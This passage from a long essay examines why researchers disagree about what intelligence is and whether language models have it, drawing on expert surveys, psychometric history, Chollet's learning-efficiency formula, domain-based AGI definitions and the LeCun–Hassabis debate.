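Researchers from different fields mostly chose the same criteria. Those who chose generalisation also tended to choose adaptability, but neither choice was strongly linked to choosing reasoning. This somewhat supports the idea that induction is central to intelligence, because generalising well is successful induction. But most respondents also chose reasoning, described in the survey as including deduction and abduction, so they would probably reject the claim that induction and intelligence are the same thing.

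The figures for what language models lack are harder to interpret. Only 53% of respondents said the models lacked embodiment, although a chatbot such as ChatGPT plainly has no body. Some may have ticked only the shortcomings they thought important, so we can't assume that the 46% who didn't tick generalisation believed the models could generalise.

Only 29% agreed that current language models were intelligent. About 56% of students agreed, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. People whose research aimed to create intelligent technology were also more likely to agree, perhaps because they know the systems better or want to believe they are succeeding.

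The survey also asked which of several living things and machines were intelligent. Nearly everyone chose humans. Cats and ants each got more votes than any machine, and language models came between ants and amoebas. This ranking shows how many researchers called each thing intelligent, not how intelligent they thought it was. Researchers who chose both ants and language models might have thought the models far more intelligent, but the survey didn't let them record this.

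The criteria respondents chose do not easily explain why ants ranked above language models. Ants have bodies and live in a physical environment, but most respondents didn't consider embodiment or interaction relevant. They may have thought that ants adapt better, since an ant can find its way home over unfamiliar ground. Or they may have compared each item with a prototype of an intelligent being and seen a resemblance more easily in an animal. Højer and colleagues did not ask which criteria ants meet, so the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

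Several respondents objected to the questions. One said that intelligence has no threshold, so yes-or-no answers make no sense. Another found it abhorrent to rank people or other beings by intelligence, and had ticked some criteria only because the form required it. When asked about tests, 62% said that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. The most popular test was one of generalisation, which 37% accepted.

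The replies date from November 2024 to January 2025, before language models solved open problems in mathematics, so the 29% figure reflects opinion about older systems. Respondents were only slightly more favourable about future systems based on similar technology, with about 60% doubting that these would be intelligent. Some of the doubters could reasonably change their minds if later systems did things they had thought impossible, but those who objected to the process rather than the results would not have that reason to do so.

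### Companions, tools and machines

How a machine is described can also change what people believe about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this with three videos, each less than five minutes long. The videos had the same introduction, narrator and account of how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions.

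The researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or no video. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

| Type of capacity | After the companion video | In the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
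| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The machine and tool videos did not clearly change beliefs about mental capacities. The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers were not merely repeating what they had heard.

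In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had a similar effect. They also asked the participants to answer factual questions with help from an imaginary language model called Theta. Which video people watched made little difference to how often they accepted Theta's answers overall. But when Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video accepted its answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

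The effects were modest, and the researchers measured them soon after a single video. The second experiment included "having intelligence" among its ten capacities but averaged it with others, such as "doing computations", so the average doesn't show how much the video changed people's use of that word. Even so, viewers became more willing to attribute mental abilities to language models without getting better evidence that the models had them.

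### Too much credit and too little

People have long credited programs with more understanding than they had. When Joseph Weizenbaum tried out ELIZA, his imitation psychiatrist, he noticed that people assumed it had "all sorts of background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability". Researchers now call this tendency the Eliza effect. It probably comes from the habit of inferring understanding from sensible replies, which works well with people. A person who replies sensibly to a worry about someone's father usually understands what a father is, while ELIZA could reply by recognizing only the key word.

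The opposite tendency is the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, after the computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he now realised that chess did not require thought.

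This change of mind was partly justified, though it may look like raising the standard after a machine had met it. Hofstadter had expected that only a general intelligence could play chess so well, and Deep Blue showed that he was wrong. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, because a person and a machine can reach the same move in different ways. The AI effect is unreasonable when someone withdraws credit only because a machine has succeeded, without learning anything about how it did so or what else it can do.

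In the survey by Højer and colleagues, fewer researchers called chess programs and other specialised systems intelligent than said the same of language models. The AI effect could explain this, but so could the researchers' criteria for intelligence, since a program that only plays chess can't generalise to other tasks. A survey could separate these explanations by asking the same people to judge an achievement before and after a machine manages it.

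### Do pigeons have little intelligence?

Sternberg (2012) remarks in *The Concept of intelligence* that in one way everyone knows what intelligence is and in another way no one does. People agree fairly well on its typical features, and they agree that humans have it. They disagree much more about cases that have only some of these features, such as an obedient child, a friendly dog or a language model.

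The pigeon is such a case, and the sceptical argument depends on the premise that it has little intelligence. None of the surveys asked about pigeons, but the premise is plausible by most of the standards people use. Pigeons cannot converse or consider all aspects of a problem. They can generalise, as they did when they sorted new images of breast tissue, but they adapt slowly when the boundary between categories changes. There is also little evidence that they reason as people do. Although the concept of intelligence is fuzzy, nearly everyone would agree that pigeons are less intelligent than people.

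The premise is less useful to the sceptic when applied to machines, because pigeons and machines have to be judged by the same standard. If intelligence means resembling Sternberg's ideal person, pigeons have very little, but a language model that reasons and converses well has more. If it means generalising, adapting and reasoning, researchers can test the model for these abilities directly, and they can't infer the result from the pigeon's score.

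The sceptic would be arguing in a circle by saying that pigeons have little intelligence because they learn by association, since the argument is supposed to prove that associative learning is not intelligent. The sceptic needs a reason that does not depend on how pigeons learn. The most obvious one is that pigeons can do only a narrow range of things, but this is much less true of language models.

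## Why has no definition of intelligence won?

Someone who says pigeons have little intelligence because they can do only a few things is judging intelligence by range of abilities. Others would judge a pigeon by how quickly it learns, or by whether it can reason. Psychologists have argued over such standards for more than a century, and computer scientists have added several of their own.

### Fourteen experts, then twenty-four

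In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators. Lewis Terman, who had adapted the first successful intelligence test for American use, said that intelligence was the ability to think abstractly. W. F. Dearborn said it was the capacity to learn, and S. S. Colvin the capacity to adjust to one's environment. Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect as "the power of good responses", judged by truth or fact. He thought people would agree about nine times in ten on whether a behaviour was mainly intellectual, but would seldom agree on exactly where to draw the line. He remarked that a great scholar might owe part of his success to eye muscles that made reading a pleasure.

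Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 exercise in 1986 with 24 experts. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that the editors used 55 categories to organise the answers, and suggest that experts' views may have moved further apart since 1921. Sternberg and Kaufman emphasise the continuity, as learning and adaptation were prominent both times. The main addition in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking.

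*Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* finds good agreement that the purpose of intelligence is adaptation to the environment, and treats learning and reasoning as ways to adapt. But a thick coat also helps an animal adapt to its environment, so agreeing on the purpose doesn't settle what intelligence is. In 1921 Terman endorsed a similar complaint about the psychologist William Stern's definition of intelligence as general adaptability to new problems. The complaint was that this definition gave no clue to the value of different kinds of adaptation.

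Psychologists came closest to agreeing on a definition in the 1990s, when 52 experts signed a statement describing intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly, "among other things". Leaving the list open probably helped the definition win agreement, which *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* describes as widespread but not unanimous.

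Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They thought many of these expressed the same idea in different words, and combined the common features into their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Some entries fit this badly. Roger Schank's, "getting better over time", would exclude a brilliant system that never improved. Howard Gardner's requires solving problems or creating products that some culture values. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) concludes that existing definitions concern different things. Some cover acting rationally now, some cover improving through learning, and some cover most of what people do, including language, feelings and education.

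### What the tests test

Psychologists were testing millions of people while they still disagreed about the definition. In 1923, the American psychologist Edwin Boring proposed in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that measurable intelligence should simply mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. Sternberg and Kaufman call this "empty and circular". Terman (1921) had already warned against defining intelligence solely by the ability to pass a given test.

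Boring meant his definition as a starting point, to be extended as evidence came in. He admitted that the everyday meaning of intelligence was much broader and wished psychologists had picked a more technical word. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and he saw no reason to doubt their competence. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and a special ability to a machine that uses the power. On this view, which his critics rarely mention, the surgeons had acquired their skill more slowly than others would have. His definition isn't quite empty, because we still have to find out whether different tests agree and what the scores predict. Its main weakness is that it gives no basis for deciding which tests to write.

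Boring's confidence came from Charles Spearman's discovery in England in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman explained this by a single general factor, which he later called g, and thought each task also needed abilities of its own. His rivals divided the mind differently. L. L. Thurstone repeatedly found seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension and perceptual speed. J. P. Guilford's scheme had 120 categories, and Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences, then eight.

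The correlations are real, but as Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916, they do not prove that a single ability causes them. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities of equal importance, and every test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even though there is no general ability. Thorndike, who was also sceptical, expected a twelve-year-old's score to predict later book-learning rather well, success with crops and machines less well, and success with people perhaps less still.

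Many psychologists now use a compromise called Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, including induction, at the bottom.

### Ten examples or ten million

Those theories describe differences between people. For machines, Legg and Hutter's definition is one of the most influential. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold a similar view, but add that the system must use information to achieve its goals.

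For Chollet, by contrast, what matters is how efficiently a system learns, so skill that a programmer built in or bought with unlimited training data earns little credit. Leaving out some weights and averages, his 2019 formula gives this credit for learning a task:

credit = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are whatever the system knew about the task at the start. Experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases go beyond what the training cases would have taught. The system's intelligence is its average credit over a chosen range of tasks.

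Suppose two learners can both sort new mushrooms into edible and poisonous with 90% accuracy, but one needed ten labelled examples to learn this and the other needed ten million. They would score the same on a test given after training. If neither knew anything about mushrooms beforehand, and each example counts as one unit of experience, the first learned a million times as efficiently.

The other terms can change this result. If the first learner's makers had built in knowledge worth 9,999,990 examples, the two learners would get equal credit. If the new mushrooms were almost identical to the old ones, the generalisation difficulty would be close to zero and neither learner would get much credit.

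Language models are hard to place on this measure. A model shown ten examples of an invented code can decode the eleventh, which looks like very fast learning. But it had already trained on an enormous amount of text, and some of that knowledge must count as priors. Nobody knows how much, since the exact quantities in Chollet's formula are uncomputable, like Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The same problem arises with people, because evolution equipped them to learn some things easily. Chollet's practical solution is to use puzzles that require only basic knowledge, such as what objects are and how to count.

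Definitions also differ on whether intelligence requires learning. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, counts a language model as intelligent in a subject if it reliably answers correctly, even if its makers have frozen it so that it can't learn. Henry Molaison's case gives this view some support. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events, but his IQ remained above average, and it would be odd to say that he had lost his intelligence. Chollet could answer that Molaison still worked out new problems as he met them, which a calculator can't do.

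### Ten domains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad, roughly human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the human mind as its model and defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten domains taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, each worth 10%, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI.

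| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understand a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keep track of a changing list of digits | 2% | 4% |
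| Long-term memory storage | Remember the gist of a story | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall but have a kind of amnesia because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable.

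A system's score depends heavily on those weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten domains omit six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen broad human abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system without a body would score 50% even if it did perfectly on every purely cognitive test. The score also depends on the type of average, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models' scores under a range of them. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. If we instead multiply the ten domain scores and take the tenth root, GPT-5's 57% becomes zero, because one of its scores is zero.

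Hendrycks and colleagues use humans as the standard for general intelligence because they consider humans the only existing example of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they can't spell.

### Worth paying for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its usefulness, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". In 2023 the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profits.

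A profit figure is easy to check, which is useful in a contract, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Brock's *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) gives the opposite case of a translator whose rates fall because of machine translation, even though she is as intelligent as before. The charter's wording is better than the profit test, since outperforming people at most kinds of work would take a wide range of abilities, but it still depends on what people happen to pay for.

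### A calculator, a pigeon and a language model

These standards give different results for three familiar cases.

| Standard | Calculator | Pigeon | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals in many environments | Almost none, since it does one job and pursues no goals | Some, since it finds food and flies home over unfamiliar country | A great deal where text or code is enough, much less in the physical world |
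| Acquiring skills efficiently | None, since it can't learn | Some, though it may need weeks of practice | High or low, depending on how we count its training |
| Covering human abilities | Arithmetic and little else | Some vision and memory, but no language or mathematics | 57% for GPT-5 |
| Doing paid work | Very useful, but only when someone operates it | Almost none today | Useful in many jobs |

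The calculator is better than any human at arithmetic, but it ranks last or nearly last by every standard except usefulness, where it easily beats the pigeon. The language model ranks well above the pigeon on human abilities and paid work. The pigeon might win on efficiency, because it learned to sort images of breast tissue from 24 examples at each magnification, though it saw them many times and had inherited a very good visual system.

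In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only if AGI meant good performance on tasks. It failed by the standards of human abilities and skill acquisition, and he could not settle it by the economic standard without evidence that AI was replacing workers. In his view, the leading definitions measure different quantities rather than offering rival estimates of the same one.

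The choice of definition also affects how much of intelligence induction could be. By Chollet's standard, induction is most of intelligence, because good induction generalises well from little experience. Legg and Hutter's definition also requires an agent to choose actions. Hendrycks and colleagues count induction as one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, which makes up a tenth of the total. The economic standard gives induction no special place. Two people could therefore agree on everything a learning algorithm does and still disagree about whether induction amounts to intelligence.

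### Are people general?

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the argument that followed. LeCun thinks that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play far worse than machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He takes intelligence to be predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan.

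Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that brains are approximate Turing machines whose architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, could invent chess at all.

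LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards.

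Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it sounds. An old home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, but it would not be intelligent until someone supplied a good one. Putnam showed in 1963 that no learner that a computer could imitate can discover every computable pattern from data. Extra time and memory don't remove that limit. A person can follow any procedure that a teacher spells out, but may not be able to find that procedure without the teacher.

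The "tiny sliver" argument is not strong either. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, almost all possible problems have no pattern to find, so failing at them is not a defect particular to people. The set of problems that have some structure and that somebody might want to solve is much smaller, and people can solve far more of them than pigeons can.

Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the main definitions. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. This seems unfair, because the measure comes in degrees and doesn't require success everywhere. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because human abilities are not truly general. They call OpenAI's definition impossible to assess, because testers would need an endless list of tasks.

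Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. Their strongest evidence is that specialized systems often outperform general ones. AlphaFold made dramatic progress on the shapes of proteins by focusing on that problem, and training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. But "any task humans can do" is about as wide a range as most people mean by "general", and they don't define what makes a task useful. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "general". They reply that words matter when a whole field is choosing its goal.

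Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, and the resources allowed. Suppose a system counts as general if it succeeds on at least 95% of tasks, and a particular system fails only at reading maps. It qualifies if map reading makes up 4% of the tasks but not if the share rises to 6%, although the system hasn't changed. LeCun and Hassabis could both be right about how general people are, since they have different sets of tasks in mind.

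### An immature concept, or several concepts

One explanation for the deadlock is that the science is young. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for the way scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it was more useful for stating general facts. A good replacement should be close to the old idea, exact, simple and fruitful. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact, but nobody would accept it because it is too far from the old idea.

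If immaturity were the whole explanation, better evidence should bring people's verdicts together. Psychologists' verdicts did converge to some extent, judging by the statement that 52 of them signed, but verdicts about machines have not. Aguilera Briones mentions the 2023 argument over whether an early version of GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. People largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted as intelligence.

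Another possible reason is that "intelligence" covers several concepts. Carnap found this with "probability". Some writers used it to mean how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, others used it to mean how often something happens in the long run, and each group criticised the other's definition as if both were defining the same concept. Disputes about intelligence look similar. Someone who says that a language model can do a great deal does not contradict someone who says that it needed far too much data to learn. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, finds that many AI practitioners view intelligence very differently from people who study human and animal minds, which also suggests that the two groups may mean different things by the word.

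Chen nevertheless proposes a single definition. Of the six candidates he compares, he prefers predictive ability, but he thinks it fails to explain how predictions lead to action and benefit. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. This addition is sensible, and AIXI needed a similar one, but a person can have one ability without the other. To say whether someone who forecasts rain perfectly but never takes an umbrella is more intelligent than someone who forecasts badly but always carries one, we would have to decide how much each ability counts.

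### A word that also praises

People keep arguing over the word "intelligence" even after the concepts it covers have been separated. The philosopher W. B. Gallie offered an explanation for such disputes in 1956, when he described some concepts in politics, art and morality as "essentially contested". Two people can agree on every fact about how a country is governed and still dispute whether it is a democracy, because the word also expresses approval and each has reasons for giving or withholding it. Aguilera Briones argues that intelligence shares several features with these concepts. Calling something intelligent is praise, intelligence has many parts, and people revise how they use the word when new cases appear. He leaves open whether intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that people on each side recognise a common example.

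This explains why it is so hard to settle the matter by proposing a new term. Hardly anyone would object to calling a calculator highly accurate at arithmetic, but calling it intelligent would annoy people, although the facts would be the same. It also explains why money and power make the dispute worse. Whoever sets the definition of AGI decides when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, and under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft this had legal consequences.

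The disagreement can't exist only because "intelligent" is a compliment. "Strong" is also a compliment, and a weightlifter and a rock climber are strong in different ways, but scholars have not collected seventy definitions of strength, as they have of intelligence. We can easily measure what each athlete lifts, and it usually matters little which one we call strong.

The philosopher Tim Crane goes further than Gallie. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he says that intelligence is an evaluative concept with no hidden nature for scientists to discover. People can think or act intelligently or unintelligently, much as they can act morally or immorally. We also praise the emotional intelligence of someone who handles people well, and Crane doubts that any deep psychological fact lies behind this praise. He accepts that scientists can study human cognitive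 capacities, but denies that a further question about the nature of intelligence remains once they have done so.

His argument is a little hasty, because a term of praise can pick out things with a common cause. "Healthy" is also evaluative, yet doctors have discovered a great deal about what makes people healthy. Whether intelligent acts have a common cause is an empirical question, which Spearman and his critics were debating long before computers existed.

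### Amounts of intelligence

Crane also denies that people, animals and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, from bacteria to philosophers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They argue that there are countless possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. A researcher could choose some weights and calculate that a system's intelligence is 3.56, but an equally reasonable choice would give a very different number. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes in the same subject. Neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score is therefore good evidence of whether a system has general intelligence.

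Brock's objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts are made up of smaller amounts, as two metres are made up of two single metres. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. An IQ score compares a person with a reference group, so someone with 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. The step from topaz to corundum roughly doubles hardness, while the next step, to diamond, roughly quadruples it. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, similarly warned readers not to mistake the first mass intelligence tests for a foot rule or a pair of scales.

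Some rankings hold despite both objections. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains of the table, so no choice of weights for those domains can put it lower. The weights do affect the size of its lead, which is 30 percentage points with equal weights but about 17 if long-term memory storage gets half the weight and the other nine domains share the rest. GPT-5 and a person who writes badly but can remember a story from last week can't be ranked this way, because each is better than the other at something.

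A single number also loses less information when abilities rise and fall together, as they do among people, which is why g is useful for comparing them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found the capabilities of various AI systems were highly correlated with the computing power used in their initial training. One number might therefore be a fair summary for comparing similar language models, but it would not follow that the same number could compare a language model with a pigeon.

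### Thermometers came first

Scientists often measure something well before they can define it. Fahrenheit and Celsius devised their temperature scales in the first half of the eighteenth century, but physicists did not explain temperature by the motion of molecules until the nineteenth. In the meantime, scientists found that thermometers filled with different liquids could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but differ in between. Even without a theory of heat, they could look for better instruments by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another.

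Psychologists have a similar defence. In the exchange *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), James Flynn says that the psychologist Arthur Jensen gave up on the concept of intelligence because experts could not agree about it and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn thinks this was a mistake. Scientific theories need a measured concept so that researchers can check whether IQ scores predict things like school achievement, but he thinks intelligence also needs a definition at another level. Thorndike said in 1921 that the value of a test score lies in how well it predicts a person's success in other intellectual tasks.

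This is a good defence of using intelligence tests on people, whose scores on different tests agree fairly well, but not yet of using them on machines. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but a person with such a score would also remember yesterday's conversation, whereas GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. An IQ test may still measure something useful in a model, but not necessarily what it measures in a person.

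Boring saw the same problem with animals, which psychologists in his day tested by making them learn a maze or open a puzzle box. He wrote that such a performance could not count as a test of intelligence until someone had shown that it correlated with the common factor in other tests. By his rule, a high score on a test written for people is little evidence of a machine's intelligence until someone has checked what else high-scoring machines can do.

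## Are current learning algorithms a primitive general intelligence?

Boring's rule implies that a high test score shows little about a machine until someone has checked what else it can do. Researchers checked this extensively in 2026, and the results changed quickly within the year. Those results have not settled whether language models have a primitive form of general intelligence, partly because "primitive" can mean at least three things.

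### An early aeroplane, an engine or a cannonball

In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a reader compared claims for AI to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we had achieved flight. A cannonball travels through the air faster than any bird, but people could have improved cannons for centuries without getting closer to an aeroplane. Although the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane never stayed up for more than a minute, it did the same thing as later aeroplanes, only much worse. A petrol engine can't fly by itself, but early aeroplanes needed one, along with wings and a way to steer.

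These comparisons lead to different predictions. If language models are like the early aeroplane, more work of the same kind should gradually remove their weaknesses. If they are like the engine, some weaknesses will remain until someone adds a missing part, such as a lasting memory. If they are like the cannonball, they will do well on tests where seeming to understand is enough, but badly on tests that require real understanding, and further training won't change that.

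### The case that machines already have it

In February 2026 *Nature* published an article by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They think current models already have general intelligence of about the human level, not just a primitive form of it.

Chen and colleagues look for breadth, meaning ability in many subjects, and depth, meaning strong performance within each one. They describe three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert work, and superhuman, revolutionary discoveries. According to Johnson, they think the best models have reached the first two. On conversation, researchers at UC San Diego found in 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Expert work includes competent creative and practical reasoning as well as olympiad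 problems. Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

Their argument is an inference to the best explanation. We can't look inside other people to check that they understand us. If someone can explain a proof, find a mistake in a contract and suggest a sensible present for a ten-year-old, we conclude that they are intelligent because nothing else explains this as well. No single answer proves it, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way, and they respond to objections to doing so.

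| Objection to language models | Reply from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, and an alien who contacted us only by radio could be intelligent |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent |
| They need too much data | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |
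| They make things up | People have false memories and biases, and state them confidently |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances were different |

Several philosophers criticized the article in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that the article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can, then calls it biased to require the tasks that involve movement. Will Conner thought it plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals when it meets a new situation. An oracle can't do this, so calling it intelligent doesn't show that it has *general* intelligence. He also pointed out that Hawking had a body and goals.

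The chess reply works if intelligence means skill, but not if it means the ability to acquire skill, since we would normally think the faster learner had more talent. The reply about mistakes is also incomplete. Another reader of Daily Nous observed that a professor can usually tell us which of her answers might be wrong, and that language models do this badly.

### A glance at the fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that good answers are not enough to infer intelligence because, as Block had argued, a machine with a big enough table of stored answers could do any task that involves typing. Maudlin added that the best explanation of an answer depends on everything we know about where it came from. In a grocery shop, we can usually tell at a glance whether something grew on a plant, but a glance would not be enough if we knew that people had spent years making objects that look like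 fruit. By this reasoning, humanlike writing alone does not show that language models are intelligent, because we know that engineers trained them to write as people do.

This is a good reason to give ordinary conversation less weight as evidence, but we can also look inside the networks. Researchers who have done so have found some general procedures, as well as many shortcuts. Maudlin also says that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but that follows only if we already know the models are unintelligent.

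In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we call what people do intelligence because we have no other explanation for it, whereas we can explain what models do by the fact that engineers optimised them to predict text. He therefore rejects the idea that people and models are equally mysterious black boxes. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

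No machine could pass this test, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. People would fail it too if neuroscientists explained every human thought by signals between cells, yet we would not conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. The phrase "optimised to predict text" describes how a system learns, which leaves open what the system does once trained.

### What LeCun and Mitchell think is missing

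LeCun denies that current language models are intelligent. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he explained why by paraphrasing the child psychologist Jean Piaget: intelligence is not what you know but what you do when you don't know. For LeCun, intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without training for them, rather than stored knowledge or trained skills.

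Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) set out what they see as missing from current AI systems in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. Six-month-old babies can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces, simply from what they have seen. Babies learn to walk by acting. They roll and crawl first, although no adult shows them how, and they improve by trying. A child also needs some way to switch between the two kinds of learning. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child use it or ask for help.

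AI researchers have built systems that learn by observation and systems that learn by action. But engineers control the switch between the two kinds of learning by choosing the data, the rewards and the order of training. This is the engine view of "primitive", in which prediction is necessary but needs other parts. LeCun used to make a stronger claim. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the end of the universe. That claim doesn't directly cover the leading models of 2026, whose training also includes pictures and rewards for solving problems.

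The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises how uneven the models' abilities are. Her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* includes this problem from a study by Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. How many does he have? The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but irrelevant details like this made several models do dramatically worse. In people, doing well at one task usually predicts doing well at similar ones. Mitchell thinks this is much less true of AI, and she quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

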